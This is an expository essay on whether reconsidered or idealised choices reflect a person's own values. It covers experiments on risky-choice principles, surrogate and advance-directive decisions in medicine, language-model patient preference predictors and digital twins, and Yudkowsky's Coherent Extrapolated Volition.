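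Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned and repeated the whole process. The table shows how often these students violated the principles, as a share of possible violations.

| | First answers | Answers at the end of the second session |
|---|---|---|
| All six principles | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Only overall probabilities matter | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Rejected options don't matter | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Transitivity | 38.1% | 5.3% |

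When two choices conflicted, the students revised them to match 46.0% of the time. When the choices already matched, students changed them only 1.9% of the time, so being asked to reconsider can't by itself explain the revisions. But this comparison doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, because students whose choices matched had no apparent error to correct. The prompt for conflicting choices told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the word "but" may have suggested a mistake, and that students may have felt they should choose options with the same letter in both formats. They suggest that future studies ask people whether they want to change a revised choice back.

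When students revised an answer, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the principles. But students whose wants changed may have formed a preference where they had none, or given up one they had, rather than corrected a mistake.

Among students who kept conflicting choices, the most common reason they gave was that the situations were different (56.8%). Another 24.9% said some options were equally good. Someone who doesn't mind which option they get can choose differently each time without making a mistake.

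After reconsidering, students violated the principle that rejected options should not affect later choices as often as before. Someone who has turned down a certain $100,000 might want to avoid any further risk, or might want to gamble again to make the first gamble worthwhile. Benjamin and colleagues tested a theory that giving up a certain sum makes people more willing to take risks, but the students' choices shifted toward more risk about as often as toward less. The researchers think some of these violations may express real preferences, though only for a minority of students.

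If reconsidering brings people closer to preferences they already had, their final answers should be much the same each time. Across the two sessions, 68.1% of the students' first answers matched, and 72.2% of their final answers did. Most students saw different amounts of money in the second session, which could justify some differences. Among those who saw the same amounts, 72.5% of first answers and 77.7% of final answers matched. Reconsidering made their choices somewhat steadier, but more than a fifth of their final choices still differed between sessions.

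Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the choices. In the model, the revisions came mainly from a fall of about 70% in the variance of random errors, with no clear change in the students' average attitude to risk. This fits the view that a first answer is a settled preference reported with random error. But the model counts every departure from expected utility theory as an error, so it can't rule out that some departures expressed what a student wanted.

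### Choosing the principles first

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly students, about six principles before showing them any lotteries, whereas the Cornell students never saw the principles stated. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could have a computer apply a principle to choices they would otherwise make themselves. These decisions could affect their pay, so they had a reason to take the decisions seriously.

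Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each principle to check whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must choose juice over tea. Participants selected the real principles about 85% of the time and their opposites about 11%.

Endorsing a principle didn't help people follow it. Participants violated the principles they had selected in 30% of the relevant choices, and those they hadn't selected in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then showed participants each conflict between their choices and a principle they had selected. Participants could change their choices, drop the principle, do both or leave everything as it was. The table shows what they did, with an everyday example of each principle.

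| Principle | Example | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you choose tea when tea, coffee and juice are available, choose tea when only tea and coffee are. | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | Prefer a 20% chance of $10 to a 10% chance of $10. | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | If you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice, choose tea over juice. | 66% | 5% | 17% |
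| Independence | If you prefer tea to coffee, prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to one between coffee and juice. | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | If you prefer the coin toss with tea to the one with coffee, still prefer it when water replaces juice in both. | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | If you choose tea over coffee once, do so every time. | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six principles | | 47% | 13% | 37% |
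| Their six opposites | | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, participants did both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain after fully understanding the implications of the principle and their choices. They conclude that many violations are mistakes, because participants were far more likely to change their choices than to drop the principle. When participants had selected an opposite rule, they more often dropped it.

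More than a third of the conflicts remained unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of them, since participants left 31% of conflicts unchanged at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. This increase could be due to chance, but in another version of the experiment, where people faced more conflicts and had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

The participants had agreed to let a principle determine their choices, but when they saw the resulting choices, they often declined to adopt them.

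Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence, a close relative of Savage's principle, with 500 people online. Three quarters selected the principle and one quarter selected its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they resolved the conflict in much the same way for either rule, changing their choices to fit it 31% of the time. If people adjust their choices as readily to an absurd rule as to a sensible one, the adjustment is poor evidence that they endorse the sensible one.

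Online participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence (36%) as to drop it (17%). Among those with above-average scores, the two responses were about equally common (27% and 30%). The lower scorers may have deferred to the rule. They may also have found it useful for choices they were unsure about. One participant did, and wrote that the choices they later changed had "troubled me most".

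### Whether the violations are mistakes

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data. The original analysis treated every conflict as a separate observation, which gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to principles tested by more of the lotteries. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this as far as they could and looked at each principle separately. People were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit a principle than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

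The lack of a clear difference doesn't show that people rejected the other four. For example, they changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with consistency, but too few had selected its opposite for a useful comparison. Bayle and colleagues say consistency needs a larger test.

A new online experiment tested independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. People who had selected the principle and violated it changed an average of 21% of the violations to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms that the principle has some appeal of its own, though people left most of their violations uncorrected. But 51% had selected the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the original laboratory experiment. That is a strange rule to want, so many of them had probably misunderstood it or weren't paying attention.

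Bayle and colleagues suggest that people rarely correct violations of independence because they reject the principle or because they find it too complicated to see that they have violated it. These explanations differ in what they imply about what people endorse, since only someone who understands a principle and breaks it anyway has taken a position on it.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) discusses recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who gave people arguments against their earlier choices and then let them choose again. Many kept violating Savage's principle, as many did in Slovic and Tversky's much smaller study. The conflict with Nielsen and Rehbeck's results is smaller than it might seem, because their participants also corrected only about a third of their violations of independence.

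Herweg and colleagues ran their own version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with 237 people in Bonn. They tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a form of consistency on which two lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes are interchangeable. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the principle and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up neither endorsing nor following it. About a quarter of cases fitted one of these descriptions, and about 70% of those were intentional. In most of the other cases the person hadn't violated the principle, and in about 16% of all cases their behaviour was too mixed to interpret.

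Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that people might have a reason to get wrong by the standards of the theory. In one problem, a single random draw determines what two lotteries pay:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but A offers a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so dominance requires people to choose A. But someone who chooses A has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that B would have paid €30. A person who expects to regret this bitterly might choose B even knowing that its odds are slightly worse.

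Whether that choice expresses an endorsed value depends on what the person thinks of regret. Some people may think regret is worth avoiding, like any other unpleasant experience. Others may see their fear of regret as a weakness, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict sees his craving, and be glad of a rule that protects them from that fear.

### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg and colleagues changed several parts of Nielsen and Rehbeck's design at once. They left out the absurd opposite rules, which might have made the real principles look better by comparison, and called a principle a "choice assistant" instead of a "rule". They also had participants review all their choices about a principle together, including those that fitted it, because repeated violations might make someone doubt the principle rather than the choices. Initial support for the principles was lower than in the original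 experiment, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence.

Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never endorsed the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck had let people revise only if they had selected a principle and then violated it. This leaves out anyone who disliked the principle from the start, whose violations are the most likely to be deliberate. Herweg and colleagues checked how much this mattered by excluding those people from their own results. They also gave 112 more people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which doesn't show what each lottery would have paid on the same draw. The table gives intentional violations as a share of the violations they could clearly classify.

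| Principle | Everyone | Only people who had endorsed the principle | Everyone, with the plainer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% | No violations |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% | 83.3% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% | 71.4% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% | 86.5% |

Leaving out people who hadn't endorsed a principle lowered the intentional share by about 30 percentage points, so a large part of the disagreement is about whom to count. The format had little effect on the intentional share for three of the principles, but it strongly affected whether people violated dominance at all. About half the participants did so when they could see the possible regrets, and nobody did when the plainer format made the better odds obvious.

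Including everyone creates its own problem, because a participant who changes nothing can be counted as violating a principle intentionally but never as making a mistake. Suppose she doesn't want the principle to choose for her, violates it, and then clicks through the revision screens without changing anything. Herweg and colleagues count her violation as intentional. If she had endorsed the principle and done exactly the same, they would have put her behaviour in the mixed group. They considered whether tiredness could explain their result, and found that in 29% of the intentional cases the person had changed their mind about the principle during the experiment. Those people were clearly paying attention, but it is harder to be sure about the rest.

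People can also decline to have a principle determine their choices without rejecting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people who agree with a principle and expect to follow it anyway have little reason to have it applied for them. Others may like making their own decisions. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of what people value than their explanation for it.

Benjamin and colleagues have a different concern about Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, which is that a simple, abstract principle can be seductive when nobody mentions the reasons for breaking it. Earlier researchers had given arguments on both sides, but nobody knows how to make opposing arguments equally persuasive. There seems to be no perfectly neutral way to ask. Explaining a principle more clearly lets researchers be more sure that people understand it, but also makes people more likely to guess what answer the researchers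 want.

### Whose preferences the revised choices express

Benjamin and colleagues report that Breig and Feldman had people make the same 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of their answers. Participants were given no hint that they had violated expected utility theory, but their average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the theory. The improvement was modest, and more consistent choices aren't necessarily closer to what a person wanted.

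Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to the preferences a person would have after full deliberation and without errors. They cite Railton and Smith for the idea that such preferences matter, and admit that they haven't tested the assumption. One test would be whether people later make real investments that match their revised choices.

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the picture of the mind behind assumptions like this. They argue that economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices treat each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives no reason to believe in this agent. Suppose a man picks whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. He may know everything about both desserts and reason without mistakes, but feel more like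 eating whatever he sees first. If so, he has made no errors, so removing errors can't reveal which dessert he really prefers.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues quote, replies that economists can speak of purified preferences without believing in an inner agent. He treats these preferences as an account of what matters most to an actual person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". He adds that the idea is of little use if nobody can learn about them from what people do.

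Hausman's reply suits the reconsideration experiments because they give people a chance to affirm or dispute the account. If the man sees both of his choices and says that he wants the fruit from now on, he has a preference he endorses, whether or not he had it before. This ratification doesn't require anything hidden inside him, but he must have been able to say just as easily that he likes choosing on impulse. Participants may not feel free to say that when they see the word "but" on the screen.

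Benjamin and colleagues divided a difficult principle into easy steps and asked students only about the steps. Anyone who accepts all of their principles, along with two technical assumptions, must accept expected utility theory as a whole, including its answers to Allais's problems. But a student could find each step obvious and still refuse to give up the certain million. This student, like DePaul's converts, who may accept every change but not the view they end up with, has to decide whether the conclusion counts against one of the steps.

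In the choice blindness experiments, people who had to defend an answer they never gave became more attached to it. A revised choice can therefore last for weeks because the person argued themselves into it. To show that the revision corrected a mistake, researchers would need evidence of what the person was originally trying to do, as well as evidence that the new choice lasted.

### From lotteries to moral values

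A mistake is easiest to recognise when the person's aim is clear. Participants in lottery experiments generally want more money, so someone who treats a 50% chance of a 50% chance as different from a 25% chance has probably misjudged how to get it, just as Alfred misjudged how to make a conscious animal happy. But moral questions are often about which aims to have, and the man torn between loyalty to his brother and telling the truth in court may have no error to correct.

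Experiments that describe the same programmes in terms of either lives saved or lives lost come closer to moral judgment. Benjamin and colleagues report that when researchers asked people to write down their reasons before choosing, the effect of the wording disappeared in one experiment and shrank in three others. In two further studies, some people saw both descriptions together, and the share of them who chose the riskier programme fell between the shares among people who saw only one.

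This middle figure doesn't show what any particular person values. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky, who ran one of the two studies, thought that if someone decides differently when the description changes, there isn't enough evidence to infer what they really prefer. A better test would follow Benjamin and colleagues' design, in which the same person answers under each description separately, then sees both answers and decides whether to change either. A doctor who did this might realise that she had always cared about the number of survivors and had misread one of the descriptions. Or she might find that she had no settled view about how much risk to take with other people's lives.

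The method would be harder to apply to the trolley problem. Arithmetic can show that two descriptions of a programme are equivalent, but it cannot show that pushing a man in front of a trolley is morally the same as switching the trolley onto him. A researcher who presented different answers to the two cases as a conflict would already be assuming that the cases are morally the same. It would be fairer to show the person both answers and ask what difference, if any, they think matters. Someone who says that pushing uses the man as a means has given a reason for treating the cases differently, and their answers are consistent unless they reject that reason elsewhere.

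## Answers for people who cannot be asked

A participant in a reconsideration experiment can choose which of two conflicting answers to keep, but a patient in a coma can't, and doctors still have to decide whether to keep the ventilator running. In most American states, the law directs them to a relative or someone the patient chose, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. Some life-and-death decisions therefore already depend on counterfactual answers.

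### Directives and substituted judgment

An advance directive is a set of instructions that people give in case they lose the ability to make medical decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* distinguishes two kinds. One names a surrogate to decide for the patient. The other, often called a living will, sets out what the patient wants, for example that doctors should not prolong their life in a persistent vegetative state.

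Many people never write a directive, and those who do can't foresee every illness. If no directive fits the case, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able. The surrogate decides by the patient's best interests only when nobody knows enough about the patient's values to do this. Courts have traditionally judged those interests by what a reasonable person would want.

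Substituted judgment idealises patients very little, because it imagines them able to decide but no wiser or better informed than they were. A surrogate could still commit the conditional fallacy by asking what the patient would want for herself if she could decide. A comatose woman who could decide would be awake, and would hardly want the same treatment for herself as for someone who will never wake. The surrogate therefore has to ask what the imagined patient would want for her actual self, as Railton does with his ideal advisor.

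*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the counterfactual question in substituted judgment, what the patient would have decided, from the normative claim that others ought to act on the answer. Most of the research concerns the counterfactual question.

### How long treatment wishes last

A living will is most useful if the wishes in it last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles on studies that followed people's wishes over time. In 17 of the 24 with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally steadier than wishes to receive one, and the wishes of seriously ill people tended to be steadier than those of older adults without a serious illness.

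Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed later research in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* and reached a gloomier conclusion. They found 25 studies with 5,711 patients in total, and in ten of the studies at least half of the patients changed their wishes.

Some of this contrast comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues treated patients as unstable if they changed their answer even once, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Suppose a woman usually says she would refuse a ventilator, but on any given day there is a 10% chance that she will say the opposite. If researchers ask her twice, there is an 18% chance that her answers will differ. If they ask seven times, the most in any of these studies, the chance of at least one difference rises to 52%, even though her chance of saying the opposite on any given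 day is still 10%.

The data fit this explanation fairly well. In the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers rose by about seven percentage points with each additional round of questions. Longer gaps between rounds made no clear difference, though 15 studies are too few to rule one out. Much of the change may therefore resemble the week-to-week wavering in people's ratings of moral dilemmas.

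Several studies linked changes in patients' treatment preferences to hopelessness, distress or a poor understanding of the prognosis. In one, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A man who asks for such treatment because he thinks it will cure him may be as wrong about the means as Lonnie was about milk, and his latest wish may then be a worse guide to his values than an earlier, better-informed one. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and their families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on documents, but by then the family may have to decide without the patient.

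### How well relatives predict

Nobody can ask a comatose patient whether a surrogate's decision was right. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that researchers instead ask patients what they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and separately ask surrogates to predict the patients' answers. In one scenario, the patient has been comatose and on a ventilator for months after a stroke. The doctor thinks recovery is unlikely and asks whether to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops.

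An earlier review by Shalowitz and others, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), combined 16 such studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted 68% of the answers correctly, whereas random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make their predictions more accurate.

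Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies with scenarios about dementia and other cognitive impairment, gives a median agreement of 71%. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners reported. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% of answers were exactly right. Over 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, and they were somewhat more accurate than the rest but still made many mistakes. When asked whether their partner would want resuscitation in their current state of health, 27% of all respondents answered wrongly, not counting those who admitted they had no idea.

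High agreement doesn't always mean that a relative knows the patient. Almost 95% of the Swiss respondents wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated with little hope of recovery, so a stranger who assumed this about everyone would have been right more often than the partners. The partners were right 81% of the time, partly because some chose "no idea". In a study of imagined strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug, and their surrogates predicted 96% of the answers. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates identified only one of the five who didn't. Substituted judgment is supposed to protect people like those five, since doctors could treat everyone else correctly by following the majority.

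Discussing a patient's wishes with a doctor might help surrogates predict them. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 60 pairs of Portuguese palliative patients and caregivers to one of two meetings with a doctor. The first group discussed the patient's answers to the official advance directive form, while the second only reviewed the patient's symptoms. Two pairs in the second group dropped out, leaving 29 in each. A month later, agreement between caregivers' predictions and patients' answers had risen on eight of the form's 12 questions in the first group and on three in the second. On resuscitation, it rose from 72% to 83% in the first group and fell from 66% to 62% in the second. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a trial this small could easily have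 missed a useful effect.

It may also be unfair to expect relatives to be much more accurate than this. In seven of the 24 studies that Auriemma and colleagues could use, no more than 70% of preferences stayed the same, so a patient's earlier answer sometimes predicted their later one little better than a relative's guess did. Even a surrogate with a perfect score would only have predicted what a patient says about an imagined illness, and people may discover once they are ill that they can bear more or less than they expected.

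### The contented patient who had refused treatment

Better prediction can't settle a case when everyone already knows what the patient once wanted. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom the medical student Andrew Firlik got to know. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) quotes Firlik calling her "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia, because she thought such a life would lack what made life worthwhile. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

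Dworkin takes the earlier Margo as the authority. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying themselves, and critical interests in having the things they value become real.
2. Others can serve someone's critical interests even when that person can no longer care about them. After a sailor dies, for example, it makes sense to preserve his beautiful wooden boat for his sake.
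3. The interests that people have defined for themselves autonomously are their most important ones.
4. Margo can no longer define such interests, but she is still the same individual, so the ones she defined earlier are still hers.
5. Withholding the antibiotics therefore respects her autonomy and also serves her most important interests.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gives authority to the patient as she is now. A decision made today can affect only the present and the future, and Margo now enjoys her life and has no wish to end it. It may be sad that her earlier wishes will go unfulfilled, but Dresser thinks following them now would achieve nothing. She also argues that dementia can change someone's psychology so much that, on one influential theory of personal identity, a new individual has replaced the old one. If so, the earlier Margo would have no more right to refuse the antibiotics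 than a stranger would.

The example of the sailor's boat provides the strongest reply to Dresser. People carry out wills and keep promises to the dead, and most of them don't think this is pointless just because the dead can't enjoy it. Dresser's argument from identity would avoid this reply, since Margo's earlier wishes would belong to somebody else, but it depends on a disputed theory. David DeGrazia points out that human beings may not essentially be persons. If they are essentially conscious minds of a simpler kind, Margo could lose everything that made her a person and still be the individual who signed the directive.

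Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, gives the strongest reply to Dworkin. She points out that his idea of autonomy combines the ability to have values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to act on her values but still believe in helping others or care deeply about her family. Her surrogate can work out how to act on those values for her, much as a secretary might for a busy employer. If she once prized independence above everything but now cares mainly about her grandchildren, refusing treatment would follow the values she used to endorse instead of those she endorses now.

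This reply doesn't help Margo if she enjoys things without valuing them. Seana Shiffrin would protect her anyway, because she can still make choices and control some of her experience. Dworkin's defenders can answer that choosing what to have for breakfast is much less important than having convictions about how to live. On their view, Margo no longer has any endorsed values about how she is treated, so anyone who wants to be faithful to her values can only follow her former ones.

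Margo's earlier self would certainly regard the change as drift, since she stopped caring about her intellect because of illness, not because of any reason or discovery. But that doesn't mean her present pleasure counts for nothing. Jaworska argues that which self prevails should depend on how much each has at stake. If the earlier self had only a mild preference for dying, perhaps to avoid complicating relations with relatives she didn't much like, the later self's interest in staying alive should prevail. More controversially, Jaworska thinks this interest can outweigh even a serious wish to keep one's life story intact, because a period of senility at the end does only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. Jeff McMahan gives priority to the earlier self, whose interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. The problem resembles weighing past and future selves,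 except that somebody else must set the weights because Margo can't.

### Predicting from similar patients

Where a patient's wishes are unknown, statistics may predict them about as well as a relative can. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios that had suitable data, the rule correctly predicted 78.5% of patients' answers and surrogates correctly predicted 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than the 68% in the earlier review.

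The rule uses no information about the patient except their medical prospects. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a more ambitious proposal, the patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler published in 2014. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, experiences, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use a patient's characteristics, such as age, religion and education, to estimate what they would want.

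Critics object that this threatens the patient's autonomy. Their concern, as *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains, is that decisions should reflect a patient's own values instead of broad correlations with race, age or social class. Suppose nine in ten retired teachers of a certain age would refuse dialysis. A retired teacher who would also refuse it wouldn't give this statistic as her reason, and one who would accept dialysis might be appalled that the statistic had been used as evidence that she would refuse.

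Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to meet the objection with a tool they call a P4. They would take a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of writing, and train it further on material from the patient, such as emails or social media posts. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what the patient would choose. Earp and colleagues argue that this is technically feasible and ethically desirable, partly because surrogates can find sole responsibility for such a decision agonising.

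*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that the choice often has no medically best answer and depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. A personalised model might pick up unusual priorities that a demographic one would miss. But most people write little about life support in their emails, so the model would have to infer a man's view of it from what he wrote about his garden, his children and his football team. Only testing can show whether it would capture his own priorities or those of a typical man who writes like him, and researchers have begun to test this on topics other than medicine.

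### Simulating one person at a time

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since repeated it with newer models. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), completed a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

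The researchers gave a language model information about each participant and told it to imitate that person. They withheld the answers they wanted it to predict and left out survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. On the remaining 150 questions, simulations that used both the interview and other survey answers matched participants' responses 72.8% of the time.

The participants' own answers two weeks apart agreed 79.5% of the time. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this retest consistency, which here gives 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 92%. Someone who knew nothing about the individuals and always gave the sample's most common answer would match 59.3% of responses, and so would score 75% on the same measure. A score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that the model has captured 92% of the person.

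A fairer measure is how much a simulation improves on always guessing the most common answer, as a share of the improvement needed to match the participants' own consistency. The combined simulations gain 13.5 percentage points out of a possible 20.2, or 67%. The table gives both measures for several prediction methods.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by retest consistency | Share of the distance from the most common answer to retest consistency |
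|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and surveys, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

A model can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so retest consistency isn't strictly a ceiling. Suppose a man has an 80% chance of answering yes to a question each time, independently of what he said before. His two answers will match 68% of the time, because he will say yes twice with a probability of 64% and no twice with a probability of 4%. A model that always predicts yes will match his first answer 80% of the time, so its normalised score will be 80 ÷ 68, or 118%. Because low consistency raises the normalised score, a high score can reflect inconsistent people as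 much as an accurate model.

Personal detail helped in this study but much less in another. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested models, often called digital twins, of people who had each answered over 500 questions. In an earlier test, the twins had an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of the people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics ranging from privacy to luxury shopping, and asked the twins the same questions.

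Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer was to the person's. For example, if the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the accuracy was 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing by this measure.

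For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who scored higher than others had twins that also scored higher. The full twins did better than the demographic models on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.15. That is still weak, and for a single patient this kind of accuracy matters most, because a hospital can learn what patients usually want without a personalised model.

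Park and colleagues may have got better results because they used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and because they predicted answers to a broad survey of attitudes from an interview and other answers on related subjects. Peng and colleagues deliberately tested the twins on unfamiliar tasks. A decision about life support might resemble either kind of test, depending on whether the patient had ever discussed anything like it.

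But Park and colleagues found that detailed information didn't improve predictions of how people would play the economic games. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by an average of 0.21. What people say about themselves seems to predict what else they will say better than it predicts what they will do with real money. This matters for surrogates because they have to make real choices.

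### What a correct prediction leaves open

Even a future P4 that always gave the answer the patient would have given would not show whether the patient would have endorsed that answer. If someone condemns divorce only out of habit, as in Watson's example, an accurate model of that person would reproduce the condemnation. Similarly, a model trained on what a man wrote during a long depression might correctly predict that he would refuse treatment next week, even though he would not endorse that refusal once he recovered.

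A more accurate simulation can't remove this problem, because a perfect copy would have the person's lapses too. It would judge the trolley cases differently if they came in a different order. If someone secretly reversed its answers on a questionnaire, it would defend the reversed answers as readily as the person would.

One remedy is to ask the model what the patient would say after careful reflection, but there is only weak evidence that a model can predict this, because researchers score these models against answers that people actually gave, mostly without much reflection. Peng and colleagues and Park and colleagues also both found that simulated people behaved more rationally than the real ones. In the economic games, for instance, they came closer to the choices that maximise earnings, which are not better choices for a woman who shares her winnings because she values fairness. A reader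 might mistake such answers for idealised versions of the person's own, when they are only what the model tends to produce for anyone.

Relatives make mistakes too, and often assume that the patient wants what they themselves would want. But a daughter can explain that her mother gave up driving, moved house and learned to use a tablet so she could keep talking to her grandchildren, and would hate to live without being able to talk to them. Others can question this explanation and compare it with what they remember. If a model gives only an 83% chance that the mother would refuse treatment, they have no reasons to discuss. The prediction may still be correct, and the mother might have endorsed it for reasons the model never represented, but nobody can tell this from the number.

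People can also endorse a way of deciding. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that advance directives could ask whether the person would prefer a surrogate or a statistical predictor to decide. If a woman chooses the predictor, she has authorised its answer even when it differs from what she would have said. A man might instead choose his wife, knowing that she is more likely than the predictor to guess wrong, because he wants the decision to be hers. Doctors who overruled her with a more accurate prediction might give him the treatment he would have picked, but they would be ignoring his wish that she decide, which mattered more to him.

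## Tests of whether an idealised answer is still the person's own

A hospital that consults a preference predictor does so for one patient at a time, and relatives can object. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed relying on idealised answers for everyone at once. He was asking what goal programmers should give a future AI far more capable than any person. He suggested that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up longer together and were more the people they wished they were, and then act on whatever these improved people agreed about. Nobody could meet the improved people and question them, so he needed ways for people as they are now to judge those answers.

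### Spread, muddle and distance

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, it is much harder to say what he would want a powerful AI to do. He would need years of education to answer, and different versions of him would probably answer differently. Today's Fred might not recognise any of those versions as himself.

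Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far an extrapolated answer has run into such trouble, and admitted that they were makeshift:

- Spread is how unpredictable the answer is. If Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow, depending on chance or on things nobody can calculate, his volition has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If Fred wouldn't want the banana once he had it, but would complain if he didn't get it, his volition is muddled.
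- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the present person, and how shaky the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

An answer can do well on one measure and badly on another. If every improved version of Carlsmith wanted the same mirror-like machines, the answer would have no spread or muddle, but its distance would be very large. Someone who will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they don't, has a volition that is muddled but easy for anyone to understand.

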